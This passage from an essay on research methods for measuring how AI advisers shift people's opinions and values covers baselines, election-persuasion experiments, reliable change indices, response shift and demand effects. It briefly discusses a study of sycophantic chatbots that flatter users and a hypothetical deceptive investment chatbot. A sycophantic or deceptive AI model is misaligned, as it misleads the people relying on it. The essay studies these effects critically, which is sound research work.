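The AI without a position moves people towards "not far enough" compared with a recording, but towards "too far" compared with the AI that argued for "not far enough". Sampling error is unlikely to explain this reversal. The two estimates differ by 0.59, and their published standard errors of 0.14 and 0.16 imply a standard error of at most 0.21 for that difference.

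The baseline also affects which side seems more persuasive. Compared with a recording, the "not far enough" version had about two and a half times the influence of the "too far" version. Compared with the AI without a position, the "too far" version had slightly more influence (0.75 against 0.59), though a study of this size can't distinguish the two. Frantzi and colleagues suggest the model argued better for the side it already leaned towards, and support this with an analysis of the conversations. But the size of the asymmetry depends on using the recording as the baseline.

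#### Two AIs on opposite sides

Some experiments have no neutral group and compare two AIs that argue for opposite sides. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) used this design before three national elections, with 2,306 participants in the United States, 1,530 in Canada and 2,118 in Poland. Participants rated their preference between two candidates from 0 to 100, talked with an AI that supported one of them, and then rated their preference again. The AI had instructions to be respectful and fact-based. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them, according to a Nature Asia press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

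In the United States, people who talked with the pro-Trump AI ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who talked with the pro-Harris AI. The corresponding gaps were 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland, for AIs with the standard instructions. These numbers are not the distance that one AI moved people. If N is the average rating that people would have given without any conversation, the calculation is

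gap = (N + influence of the first AI) − (N − influence of the second AI) = sum of the two influences

N cancels out, so the experiment can measure the sum of the two AIs' effects without a control group. But a gap of 10 points could mean that each AI moved people by 5, or that one moved them by 10 and the other had no effect.

Before-and-after changes help show how much each AI contributed to the gap. In Canada, people moved 4.6 points towards Mark Carney after talking with the AI supporting him, and 5.2 points towards Pierre Poilievre after talking with the AI supporting him. In Poland, both changes were about 5.2 points. The reported 10-point gap therefore corresponds to roughly 5 points of movement in each direction, assuming that views would not have changed without the conversations. If everyone in Canada had drifted 1 point towards Carney for some other reason, the effect of the pro-Carney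 AI would be about 3.6 points and that of the pro-Poilievre AI about 6.2, with the same total.

The split isn't always so even. When Lin and colleagues measured how likely Trump supporters were to vote, the gap between the two AIs was 2.2 points. Almost all of it came from the pro-Trump AI, which raised their stated likelihood by 2.6 points, while the pro-Harris AI changed it by a non-significant 0.2 points.

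Vargiu and Nai (2025) write in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, that the American conversations increased support for a candidate by around 2 to 3 points, more than the average effect of political advertising. But the American figure of 2.9 points is the gap between people who talked to opposing AIs, and an even split would give each AI about 1.4 points. If the advertising studies compared people who saw an advertisement with people who did not, 1.4 is the fairer number to compare with their results. A figure of about 4 points, also quoted for the American experiment, does not match the overall gap. It may refer to people who initially opposed the AI's candidate, since they moved further than supporters did.

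Vargiu and Nai estimate that advertising changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. Among Americans assigned to talk with an AI supporting Harris, the share who said they would vote for her rose by 2.1 points. The equivalent rise for Trump was 1.4 points. The AIs therefore probably still have a larger effect than advertising after the change of baseline, but the difference is smaller than the headline comparison suggests.

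Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment, this time with a control group, with 501 people in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. Strong opponents who talked with an AI in favour of the measure ended up 14.8 points more supportive than those in the control group. Strong supporters who talked with an AI against it ended up 5.6 points less supportive than those in the control group. People with less extreme views talked with an AI on one side or the other, and the two groups ended up 22.7 points apart. That gap combines the effects of both AIs, so it can't be compared directly with the other two figures. If each AI contributed half, its effect was 11.4 points, which is less than the effect on strong opponents.

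Researchers can also compare an AI with the same AI under different instructions, which shows what a particular technique adds. When Lin and colleagues told the AIs not to use facts or evidence, the gap between candidates fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Without facts, the AI arguing for the Polish candidate Karol Nawrocki moved his supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent. Telling the AIs not to personalize their arguments did not significantly change the gap in Poland.

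### What people would otherwise have done

These baselines can all be useful, but not all of them measure AI advisers' effect on society. Tappin argues that the right comparison for measuring that effect is whatever people would have done without the adviser. Similarly, medical researchers usually test a new drug against the existing treatment that patients would otherwise get.

His main example is a study in *Science* on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users. Participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with either a sycophantic AI or a non-sycophantic one. Those who talked with the sycophantic AI were more convinced they were in the right and less inclined to apologize. The study concluded that sycophancy is harmful. It also found that chatbots affirmed people's actions 49% more often than humans did.

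Tappin accepts that the experiment shows the effect of more sycophancy compared with less. He doubts that it shows the effect of using a chatbot, because without one, most people would probably talk to a partner or friend, who may also take their side. In one of the experiments, the non-sycophantic AI had instructions to regard the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable, and few friends would be that harsh. The humans in the 49% comparison were mostly strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. Tappin says the study did not test whether friends flatter more than chatbots do, and he doesn't claim that they do.

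This argument seems right for questions about the overall effect of AI use, but less so for questions about design. A developer who can make a chatbot more or less sycophantic needs to know how that changes its effect on people, which the *Science* study measured directly. If the less sycophantic version gives people better judgement, the developer has a reason to choose it, even if advice from friends leaves people with worse judgement than either version does.

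To apply Tappin's baseline, researchers need to know what people would have done and how often. Suppose half the users of the adviser in the first table would otherwise have got no information, 30% would have searched the web and 20% would have asked a well-informed friend. Its average influence is then

0.5 × 11 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × (−2) = 6.0 points

This assumes that the adviser affects all three kinds of people equally, but people who would have searched the web may be harder to persuade than people who would have done nothing.

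The number of people who listen matters too. In a hypothetical campaign, a chatbot might move the people who talk to it by 10 points compared with no message, and a video advertisement might move its viewers by 0.7. If 3% of voters are willing to talk to the chatbot and 60% watch the advertisement, the chatbot moves the electorate by 0.3 points on average and the advertisement by 0.42. Tappin thinks getting people's attention is the main obstacle to mass persuasion, and Vargiu and Nai note that people outside experiments can ignore an AI and hear many competing messages.

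#### When the alternative is biased

What people would have done without the adviser may be a poor standard for judging it. One referee of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an earlier version of the *Nature* paper, pointed out in the published peer reviews that cable news, social media posts and the theories of friends and relatives also have well-known flaws and biases. The referee suggested that readers might therefore find the results mildly reassuring.

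This reassurance has limits. Suppose a balanced review of the evidence on nuclear power would leave people at 55, the adviser leaves them at 61, and a partisan news channel leaves them at 70. Relative to the news channel, the adviser's influence is −9, and people who switch from the channel to the adviser end up closer to the balanced view but still 6 points away from it. A company could make almost any bias look like an improvement by choosing a bad enough alternative for comparison. Tappin accepts part of this point, since he thinks chatbots should do better than the average political advertisement. Judging the adviser itself requires a separate standard, such as a reference work or the views people reach after organized discussion.

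#### When everyone uses AI

The alternatives also change as AI use spreads. Tappin gives the example of a friend you would have called, who is now busy with their own chatbot. In the calculation above, suppose that 80% of the adviser's users would now use another AI if they couldn't use this one, 10% would search the web and 10% would do nothing. The average influence falls from 6.0 points to

0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.2 points

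The adviser still leaves people at 61, but its influence relative to the alternatives has fallen because most of them are now similar systems. The lower figure is correct for someone choosing between advisers, but it greatly understates how much AI advice as a whole has shifted opinion.

People who never use AI still hear its arguments from friends, journalists and politicians who do. Statisticians call this interference, meaning that one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. If advised people average 61 and interference raises the "no information" group's average from 50 to 58, the adviser's measured influence drops from 11 points to 3. In the extreme case, everyone ends up at 61 and the measured influence is zero, although public opinion has moved by 11 points since the first adviser appeared.

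Tappin recommends borrowing methods from research on what social media use replaces, such as time-use diaries and experiments in which people give up a service for a while. These would provide much better evidence about what people would currently turn to instead of an AI adviser. But they can't recreate a society without AI advice, because someone who gives up chatbots for a month still talks to people who use them. Researchers could randomly assign whole communities instead of individuals, but people also pass arguments between communities. Surveys from before AI advisers became common avoid this problem, but many other things have changed public opinion since then.

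### The missing baseline in the EU AI Act

A law can also depend on a baseline. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to cause people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Companies that break this rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. As far as Tappin can tell, neither the Act nor its guidelines specify what "otherwise" means. It could mean having no contact with AI, using a different version of the same system, or using other sources.

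The choice of comparison could decide a case. Suppose 60 out of every 100 users of a deceptive investment chatbot buy a harmful product, and 30 out of 100 similar people would buy it without any AI. The chatbot must have changed the decision of at least 30 of the 60 buyers. The number could be higher if it also dissuaded some people who would otherwise have bought the product. If the comparison is instead with an honest version of the chatbot, and 50 out of 100 similar people would buy the product after talking with it, the minimum falls to 10 of the 60.

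There is a reasonable case for using the honest version as the baseline, because the Act prohibits certain techniques, not advice in general. But this baseline would be hard to apply if the company never built such a version, and the parties could disagree about what that version would have told people. Tappin knew of no major enforcement case as of mid-2026, so regulators and courts may be the first to settle the question.

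## Telling a change of values from a change of opinion

A good baseline shows how much the adviser shifted a person's views, but not whether the shift was in their values or their opinions. Someone may change their mind about a policy after talking with an AI and still hold the same values. The difference matters because a changed value would affect many later judgements, while a changed opinion may affect only one.

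A man rates his support for a tax on meat at 30 out of 100. An adviser describes how pigs and chickens live on large farms, and afterwards he rates the tax at 50. He may have learned a fact, such as how little space the animals have. He may have reread the question and realized that the tax wouldn't also cover milk and eggs. He may have always thought cruelty to animals was wrong, but seen the tax only as a matter of prices until the adviser connected it to cruelty. Or he may now give animal suffering more weight against cheap food than he used to, which would be a change in his values.

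A simple invented model shows why his rating can't separate these cases:

support = 10 + w × s

Here, s is how much suffering he believes the tax would prevent, from 0 to 100, and w is the weight he gives it. At first s is 40 and w is 0.5, so his support is 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30. If he comes to believe the tax would prevent twice as much suffering, his support rises to 10 + 0.5 × 80 = 50. If his belief stays the same and the weight doubles, his support also rises to 10 + 1 × 40 = 50.

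Researchers can separate the two by fixing the belief in the question: "Suppose the tax would prevent suffering at level 80. How strongly would you support it?" If only his belief changed, he answers 50 both before and after the conversation. If the weight changed, his answer rises from 50 to 90. Other questions help with the remaining explanations:

| What changed | Extra questions, before and after | Answers that would suggest it |
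|---|---|---|
| A factual belief | How much space does a farm pig have? | His estimate changes, but his answer to the "suppose" question doesn't |
| His reading of the question | What would the tax cover? | He describes a different tax |
| Where he applies a value | What matters in deciding on this tax? How wrong is it to hurt an animal for a trivial reason? | He mentions suffering for the first time, but judges cruelty as he did before |
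| The value itself | How much more would you pay for meat from animals that suffered less? Should shops sell fur? | He gives up more for animals, even in cases the adviser never mentioned |

These extra questions can influence people, as any first rating can, so the control group has to answer them too. It is also hard to tell whether someone has acquired a new value or is applying an old one more widely. A person who already cared about animal suffering and starts to consider it in everything they buy will behave much like someone whose values have changed.

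### Instruments for measuring values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as broad goals that guide people's lives. In the latest version of his questionnaire, people read 57 short descriptions of someone else and rate from 1 to 6 how much they resemble that person. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* quotes one description, "It is important to her to care for nature". Three descriptions measure each of 19 values, including achievement, tradition and concern for nature.

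Some people give high ratings to almost everything, so researchers usually subtract each person's average across all 57 items. Someone who averages 4.2 overall and 5.0 on the nature items gets a score of +0.8 for nature. This centring fits Schwartz's theory, in which the relative priority of values guides behaviour. But if an adviser made every value seem half a point more important to someone, the centred scores would not change.

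The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 has 36 items on six areas of moral concern: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. In *The immorality of too much money*, people rate each statement from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"), and researchers average the ratings for each area. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026), in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, plan to use a seven-point scale, so a half-point shift would not mean the same thing in both versions.

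Moral vignettes are short descriptions of particular acts, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. People rate how wrong each act is, and researchers average the ratings. Vignettes suit experiments with AI advisers because the adviser can discuss the same act that people rate. But because the discussion is about that act, a changed rating may reflect only a changed opinion of it.

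A trade-off task makes people choose between things they could all rate as extremely important on a questionnaire. In a common version, people choose nine times among three ways of dividing points between themselves and a stranger. One option gives the chooser the most points, another gives the most to the two people together, and the third gives the chooser the biggest lead over the stranger. Researchers usually classify people by the type of option they choose at least six times. For the meat tax, they could test how the man weighs animal welfare against cheap food by offering him the same cut of meat from better-treated animals at rising prices and recording the price at which he stops buying it.

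#### Stability on retest

To use any of these instruments before and after advice, researchers need to know its retest correlation. Validation studies often report Cronbach's alpha instead, which measures how well the items for one value agree in a single sitting. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave Schwartz's questionnaire to 9,590 people and found alphas from 0.47 for humility to 0.81 for concern for nature. When they combined the 19 values into four broad groups, the alphas were between 0.83 and 0.90. The older Moral Foundations Questionnaire did worse in some samples, where Musa and colleagues report alphas as low as 0.24 for loyalty.

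A low alpha is a warning sign, but a high one doesn't show that someone would give the same answers two weeks later. The safest source for the retest correlation is the study's own control group, which answers the same questions over the same interval. A figure from another study is riskier because the interval may differ, and people remember more of their answers after ten minutes than after a month.

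### How far one person has to move

Even with a reliable questionnaire, a change in one person's score may be noise. Psychotherapists have the same problem when they want to know whether a client has improved. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, set out what is now a standard solution, the reliable change index:

reliable change index = (x₂ − x₁) / (SD × √(2(1 − r)))

Here x₁ and x₂ are the person's first and second scores, SD is the standard deviation of scores across people, and r is the retest correlation. Blampied explains the derivation in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*. Each score is a true score plus an error, and the errors have a standard deviation of SD × √(1 − r). The difference between two scores contains two errors, so its error variance is twice that of a single score, which is why there is a 2 under the square root. If the true score hasn't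 changed, the index will fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time.

With an SD of 1 and r = 0.8, the denominator of the index is √0.4, or about 0.632, so a person's score has to change by more than 1.96 × 0.632 ≈ 1.24 points to exceed noise at the 95% level. In Jacobson and Truax's example, a client's score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 on a scale with an SD of 7.5 and the same retest correlation. The index is 15 / 4.74 = 3.16, so the improvement is probably real.

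The threshold depends heavily on the retest correlation:

| Retest correlation r | Change needed, in standard deviations | Change needed if SD is 25 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 49 |
| 0.7 | 1.52 | 38 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 31 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 22 |

These changes are large compared with the effects of AI advisers. In the first two British studies that compared AI with human persuaders, the average influence was 13.9 points. If a conversation moved everyone by exactly that much, only about 14% of people would cross the 31-point threshold. Blampied therefore recommends classifying the others as "indeterminate" rather than unchanged.

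Some people also cross the threshold by chance. Among 1,000 people who receive no advice, about 25 would show a "reliable" increase and another 25 a "reliable" decrease. So a count of advised people who changed means little without the same count from a control group. The index also doesn't correct for regression to the mean, so it is less trustworthy for people whose first score was extreme.

### When the scale or the concept changes

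The reliable change index assumes that the question means the same thing to a person both times. In 1976, Robert Golembiewski and two colleagues, who studied attempts to change organizations, distinguished three kinds of change in people's answers. Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980), in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, describe them as follows:

- Alpha change is real movement, measured on a scale that has stayed the same. (It has nothing to do with Cronbach's alpha.)
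- Beta change is a recalibration of the scale, so that someone who rated a behaviour 2 now rates the identical behaviour 3.
- Gamma change is a redefinition of the concept itself. After a training course, for instance, "peer leadership" may mean something quite different to employees.

*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* describes an imagined patient whose ratings show how beta change can mislead. He rates his pain as 8 before radiation therapy and 5 afterwards. When his doctor asks about the improvement, he says the 8 should have been a 6. On his current scale, his pain has fallen by 1 point, not 3.

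The same could happen with values. A woman who rates her concern for animals at 5 out of 6 may hear from an adviser about people who have given up meat and leather and donate a tenth of their income to animal charities. She might then lower her rating to 3, although she cares as much as before.

#### An adviser that redefines fairness

A before-and-after comparison can completely miss gamma change, in which a person redefines the concept being rated. Suppose a manager thinks a fair bonus is an equal one and rates the importance of fairness at 5 out of 6. An adviser persuades her that fairness means rewarding people in proportion to what they contribute. She still rates fairness at 5, so the measured shift is zero, but she would now split a bonus between two employees 80/20 instead of 50/50.

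The error can also go the other way. If the adviser expands "fairness" to include honesty and kindness, her rating of it may rise even though she gives none of the three more weight. Random assignment doesn't help with either problem, because only the advised group hears the new definition.

Some questions are more likely than others to miss a change in how people understand a word. In the older Moral Foundations Questionnaire, people rated how relevant "whether or not someone acted unfairly" was to a moral decision, an item quoted in *Future of nature, our future*. An adviser could change what people mean by "unfairly" without affecting this rating. The newer questionnaire measures equality and proportionality separately, so the manager's equality score should fall and her proportionality score should rise. Asking her to divide an actual bonus would be better still, because the task needn't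 use the word "fair".

#### Attempts to detect the problem

One way to check for recalibration is to have people rate their earlier state again after the treatment. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces this "then-test" to a 1979 study of a programme to reduce dogmatism. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet said in interviews that the programme had helped. George Howard and his colleagues suspected that participants now judged their own dogmatism more strictly. They proposed comparing the final rating with a new rating of the earlier state, because people make both by the same standard. However, the test relies on people remembering what they used to think, and they may adjust their memories to tell a consistent story.

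Bedeian and colleagues propose a statistical correction that doesn't depend on memory. In a workplace survey, employees rate how things are and how they would like them to be. If all of someone's ideal ratings go up by 1 between surveys, Bedeian and colleagues infer that her scale has moved, and add 1 to her first ratings of how things are. A rise from 3 to 4 in one of those ratings then counts as no change.

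This correction would be a mistake in a study of values, because people's values are largely their ideals. Bedeian and colleagues assume that ideal ratings can't show real change, so their method would remove a genuine change of values as measurement error. Health researchers have a similar category, reprioritization, in which patients change how important they consider different parts of their lives. They treat it as a source of bias in scores, but it may be the very change that researchers studying values want to find.

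Measurement invariance tests look for a change of meaning in the pattern of answers across many people. They use a model of each item:

answer = τ + λ × value + error

Here λ (lambda) is how strongly the answer depends on the underlying value, and τ (tau) is the item's starting level. With τ = 1, λ = 0.5 and a value of 6, the expected answer is 4. If τ rises to 1.5, the expected answer rises to 4.5, although the value is still 6.

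Researchers first check that the same items still group together (configural invariance). Next they check whether the model still fits when λ must be equal on both occasions (metric invariance), and then when τ must be equal too (scalar invariance). Wang and colleagues, who used these tests to compare sexes and age groups, treat a drop of less than 0.01 in a standard index of fit as negligible and a drop of more than 0.02 as substantial.

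Comparing average scores requires all three kinds of invariance, a standard that is hard to meet even without an adviser. According to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire reached metric but not scalar invariance across countries, so differences between national averages may not be meaningful.

Researchers could run the same tests on the advised and control groups after the conversation. If the adviser had changed what people meant by fairness, an item about equal shares might correlate less with the other fairness items, which would lower its λ. But the tests need large samples, and they can miss a shift in meaning that affects every item in the same way, because it looks the same as a real change in the value.

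### The Hong Kong experiment on moral judgements

The experiment in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* had 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong and 23 years old on average. They judged eight one-sentence vignettes, including one about a manager promoting his relative despite her poor performance and one about a judge taking on a criminal case although he is friends with the defendant. The researchers chose events that people in a pilot study had rated near the middle of the scale, so that ratings could move in either direction. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants answered again.

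Participants rated how immoral each event was from 1 to 9, and how much punishment the person deserved. They then talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the event again. For four of the events, the chatbot discussed what had happened and tried to change the participant's immorality rating. For the other four, it chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

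The first rating determined the direction of persuasion. If it was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, and if it was below 5, the chatbot argued for a stricter judgement. At exactly 5, the direction was random. The average immorality ratings were:

| Events | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter judgement (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
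| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The changes were statistically significant when the chatbot argued in either direction, but not after the neutral chats. The effect on punishment was much weaker. Participants' punishment ratings moved slightly in the chatbot's direction right after the conversation (p = 0.026), but two weeks later the difference from the control events was not significant (p = 0.62). When the team analysed the two directions separately, the only significant change was an increase in punishment ratings at follow-up among people who had heard arguments for strictness.

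#### Whether values changed

The results don't show that participants' values changed. To encourage leniency, the chatbot was told to bring up motives, pressure from the situation, missing information and whether the harm could be undone. These are mostly ways to reinterpret an event, which is easy to do when the description is only one sentence long. For example, a participant may have become more lenient after deciding that no other judge was available, while still believing that judges should be impartial.

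The weak effect on punishment also makes a deeper change less likely, since someone with stricter standards would presumably want more punishment. The team replies that the chatbot had instructions to change only immorality ratings, and that punishment is a separate judgement. That may explain the weak effect, but it also suggests the influence was fairly narrow.

Three of the eight events could be used to test for a change in values because they all involve favouritism: the judge, the manager, and a teammate who passes the ball only to his close friends. If people who discussed the manager also became more lenient about the judge and the teammate, without discussing them, that would be much better evidence that a general standard had changed. The stable average for the control events doesn't show whether this happened, because participants first rated each event just before the conversation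 in that round, so an earlier conversation could have affected both ratings.

The sample is also too small, and its participants too alike, to support broad claims about "human moral values". The experiment cannot show which individuals changed, either. In the pilot study, ratings of the events had standard deviations between 2.0 and 2.8. If the retest correlation were 0.8, a participant's rating of a single event would have to change by about 2.5 to 3.5 points to exceed noise.

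#### Whether the direction rule created the effect

The rule for choosing a direction pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, which is also how regression to the mean would have moved them. The control events' average started near the middle, so regression would have changed it little. If ratings centred on 5.5 and had a retest correlation of 0.8, regression alone would lower an average of 7.48 by 0.40, most of the observed 0.50-point fall. It would raise an average of 3.19 by 0.46, about a third of the observed 1.25-point rise. The real correlation is probably higher because the ratings were only five minutes apart. At 0.95, regression would account for only about 0.1 points of either change.

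The same problem affects the team's overall "persuasion index", which divides each change by the first rating. For persuaded events, any movement in the chatbot's direction counts as positive. For control events, increases count as positive and decreases as negative. If one rating drifted from 8 to 7 and another from 3 to 4 without any influence, the average index would be (0.125 + 0.333) / 2 = 0.23 for persuaded events and (−0.125 + 0.333) / 2 = 0.10 for control events.

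The team says it ruled out regression to the mean. In a further analysis, it split the control events into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5, and compared each group with the persuaded events that started on the same side. Only the persuaded ratings changed significantly over the five minutes. The difference in change between persuaded and control events was significant for both strictness (p = 0.008) and leniency (p = 0.045). This is the right comparison, and it makes regression an unlikely explanation for the whole immediate effect, though the evidence for leniency is weak.

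The reply is less convincing for the two-week follow-up. By then, ratings of the high-rated control events had also fallen significantly, which the team attributes to regression to the mean. Ratings of the events for which the chatbot had argued for leniency held steady after the conversation, which the team takes as evidence that persuasion lasted. But this means the gap between the persuaded and control events narrowed after the first day, so some of the drop seen at two weeks would probably have occurred without the chatbot. The most useful test would compare the change from the first rating to the last in both groups, but the supplement tests only the change during the conversation and the change after it.

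Because the control chats were about unrelated topics, they also can't rule out that just thinking about an event for five minutes makes people's judgements more moderate. Randomly choosing which direction to argue would largely solve both problems. Among people who started at 8, some would hear arguments for leniency and others for strictness, and regression or reflection alone could not explain any difference between them.

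#### An earlier experiment with random advice

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, assigned the direction of the advice at random. In December 2022, they asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and its answers sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Each participant read one of these answers and then judged one of two dilemmas about a runaway trolley. In one, the participant could divert the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person instead of five. In the other, stopping it required pushing a large stranger off a bridge.

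Participants were more likely to approve of the sacrifice if the advice had argued for it, and in the bridge dilemma the advice reversed the majority view. The advice had a similar effect whether participants were told it came from ChatGPT or from a moral adviser. Participants gave no rating before reading the advice, so regression to the mean from extreme first answers can't explain the result.

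Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people for the experiment but analysed only the 767 who could afterwards identify both the source of the advice and what it recommended. They had planned this in advance, but selecting people by answers they gave after the advice can undo the random assignment.

Krügel and colleagues conclude that participants adopted ChatGPT's moral stance as their own. Their main evidence comes from asking participants what they would have judged without the advice. Eighty percent said they would have made the same judgement, but the answers across all participants still differed according to the advice they had read. This suggests that participants underestimated the advice's influence, but it doesn't show that they had acquired a new principle, since each person judged only one dilemma. Asking them afterwards about a surgeon who could kill one patient to save five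 would have been a better test.

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024), a follow-up with 1,925 people across two studies, found that ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as expert advice did. It didn't affect every decision, and those based on negative emotions were particularly resistant. This unevenness fits the idea that advice changes judgments case by case, although a changed value could also affect some decisions more than others.

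## Whether people report what they really think

These ratings of opinions and values all depend on people answering honestly. A man whose reported support for a meat tax rises from 30 to 50 after talking with an adviser may have changed his mind, or his actual support may still be 30.

He might be trying to please the researchers (a demand effect) or responding to the chatbot. If he has just told the chatbot that it made a good point, giving the same rating as before may feel rude or inconsistent. Or the conversation may have left him angry about factory farms, and he gives the higher number in protest, whatever he thinks of the tax. Answering to show a feeling or loyalty is called expressive responding. It is a particular worry in party politics, where people may give answers that flatter their side without believing them.

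These motives can also hide an adviser's influence. A loyal party supporter may privately accept the adviser's argument against one of the party's policies but refuse to admit it in a survey.

### Why persuasion studies are exposed

Participants in an ordinary survey experiment find it fairly hard to guess what the researchers want. Each participant sees one version of a text and may not know that other versions exist. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, gave participants a list of six or seven hypotheses and asked them to pick the one behind the experiment they had just completed. Only 33% of those who had received no extra information chose correctly.

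Experiments on AI persuasion make their purpose easy to guess. A participant rates a policy, an AI argues for it for several minutes, and the participant rates it again. Researchers try to make the purpose less obvious. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), participants rated defence spending from 1 to 8 before and after a conversation with a chatbot, and the researchers avoided drawing attention to how the chatbot framed its arguments. But it is hard to hide which side a chatbot supports when it argues for that side throughout.

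Asking twice can also make an adviser's influence look smaller, because participants may feel pressure to hold stable opinions. Mummolo and Peterson mention a study of political messages whose designers asked the key question only at the end to avoid this pressure. The wish for consistency that may explain the results of Jordan and colleagues has the same effect.

#### Why an unrelated chat does not solve the problem

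A control group removes a demand effect only if both groups feel it equally:

observed influence = true influence + demand effect in the advised group − demand effect in the control group

Suppose one group discusses nuclear power with an AI that supports it, and the control group discusses recycling. When the researchers ask about nuclear power again, both groups can tell that they care about the subject, but only the first group has seen which way they want opinions to move. If the AI's true influence is 10 points, and the first group adds 3 points to be helpful while the control group adds none, the measured effect is 13 points.

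*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019) gives an example in which a participant's guesses about what the researchers want produce the whole measured effect. The participant would like to give a stranger $4 out of $10, whether or not the stranger knows about the choice. When the stranger knows, the participant infers that the researchers want generosity and gives $5. When the stranger doesn't know, the participant infers that the researchers want selfishness and gives nothing. The experiment finds that the stranger's knowledge raises giving by $5, but the true effect is zero.

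Comparing two AIs on opposite sides makes demand effects a bigger problem, because the effects in the two groups add up. In the Canadian election experiment, the two groups ended up 10 points apart. If each group had moved 2 points towards its AI's candidate just to oblige the researchers, demand effects would account for 4 of those 10 points.

### Putting bounds on the demand effect

Instead of trying to hide their purpose, researchers can deliberately create a demand effect and measure how much it changes the answers. In the method of de Quidt and colleagues, the researchers tell some people in each group that they expect higher answers than normal, and others that they expect lower ones. They then combine the results in the least and most favourable ways:

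lowest influence = (advised, told "lower") − (control, told "higher")

highest influence = (advised, told "higher") − (control, told "lower")

An invented example with average ratings of nuclear power shows the calculation:

| | Told to expect lower answers | Told nothing | Told to expect higher answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advised group | 59 | 62 | 64 |
| Control group | 49 | 50 | 52 |

The usual estimate is 62 − 50 = 12 points. The lowest is 59 − 52 = 7 and the highest is 64 − 49 = 15. The true influence should therefore lie between 7 and 15 points, so demand alone can't explain the result.

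The method assumes that people don't, on average, do the opposite of what the researchers ask. De Quidt and colleagues checked this by having people play a game about giving or investing money, then asking them to play again and choose a higher or lower amount than they normally would. About 65% changed their choice as requested, 30% did not change it, and only 5% changed it in the opposite direction.

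The method also assumes that the instruction gives participants a stronger signal of what the researchers want than they would have picked up on their own. De Quidt and colleagues used a weak wording, which states what the researchers expect, and a strong one, which tells participants that they "will do us a favor" by choosing more or less than they normally would. A stronger instruction makes the bounds more likely to be valid, but also wider.

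The researchers tested the method in seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants and 11 standard tasks from economics. The gap between people asked for more and people asked for less averaged 0.13 standard deviations with the weak wording and 0.6 with the strong wording. In one task, participants alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, and the researchers paid some of them by results. With the weak wording, the effect of pay on effort was between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations, and with the strong wording it was between 0.23 and 1.21. Both ranges are above zero, so it is safe to say that pay increased effort.

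On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average response of 0.13 standard deviations to the weak wording is about 3 points, and the average response of 0.6 to the strong wording is 15. If both groups in an experiment responded to the wording by these amounts, and their undistorted answers lay halfway between the two extremes, a measured influence of 10 points from an AI adviser would have bounds of about 7 to 13 with the weak wording. With the strong wording the bounds would be −5 to 25, which would leave even the direction of the influence in doubt.

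#### When the conversation is a stronger signal than the instruction

The weak wording may not work in persuasion experiments. A participant who has spent ten minutes hearing the case for nuclear power may not believe a sentence saying that the researchers expect her to give it a low rating.

De Quidt and colleagues model how people combine the two signals. Call a participant's belief about the researchers' wishes +1 if she is certain they want high answers, −1 if she is certain they want low ones, and 0 if she has no idea. If she gives the conversation a reliability of c and the instruction a reliability of i, both between 0 and 1, and the two point in opposite directions, then

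belief = (c − i) / (1 − c × i)

With c = 0.95 and i = 0.5, her belief is 0.45 / 0.525, or about +0.86, so she still thinks the researchers want a high rating even though they told her the opposite.

This can push the lower bound above the true influence. Suppose the adviser raises ratings from 50 to 54, and complete certainty about the researchers' wishes would move anyone's rating by 10 points. Advised people told to expect lower answers would average 54 + 8.6 = 62.6. Control participants have only the instruction to guide them, so those told to expect higher answers would average 50 + 5 = 55. The lower bound would then be 7.6 points, almost twice the true influence of 4. To guard against this, a team could ask participants afterwards what they thought the researchers wanted, and use the bounds only if the instruction had changed those beliefs.

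### How large demand effects usually are

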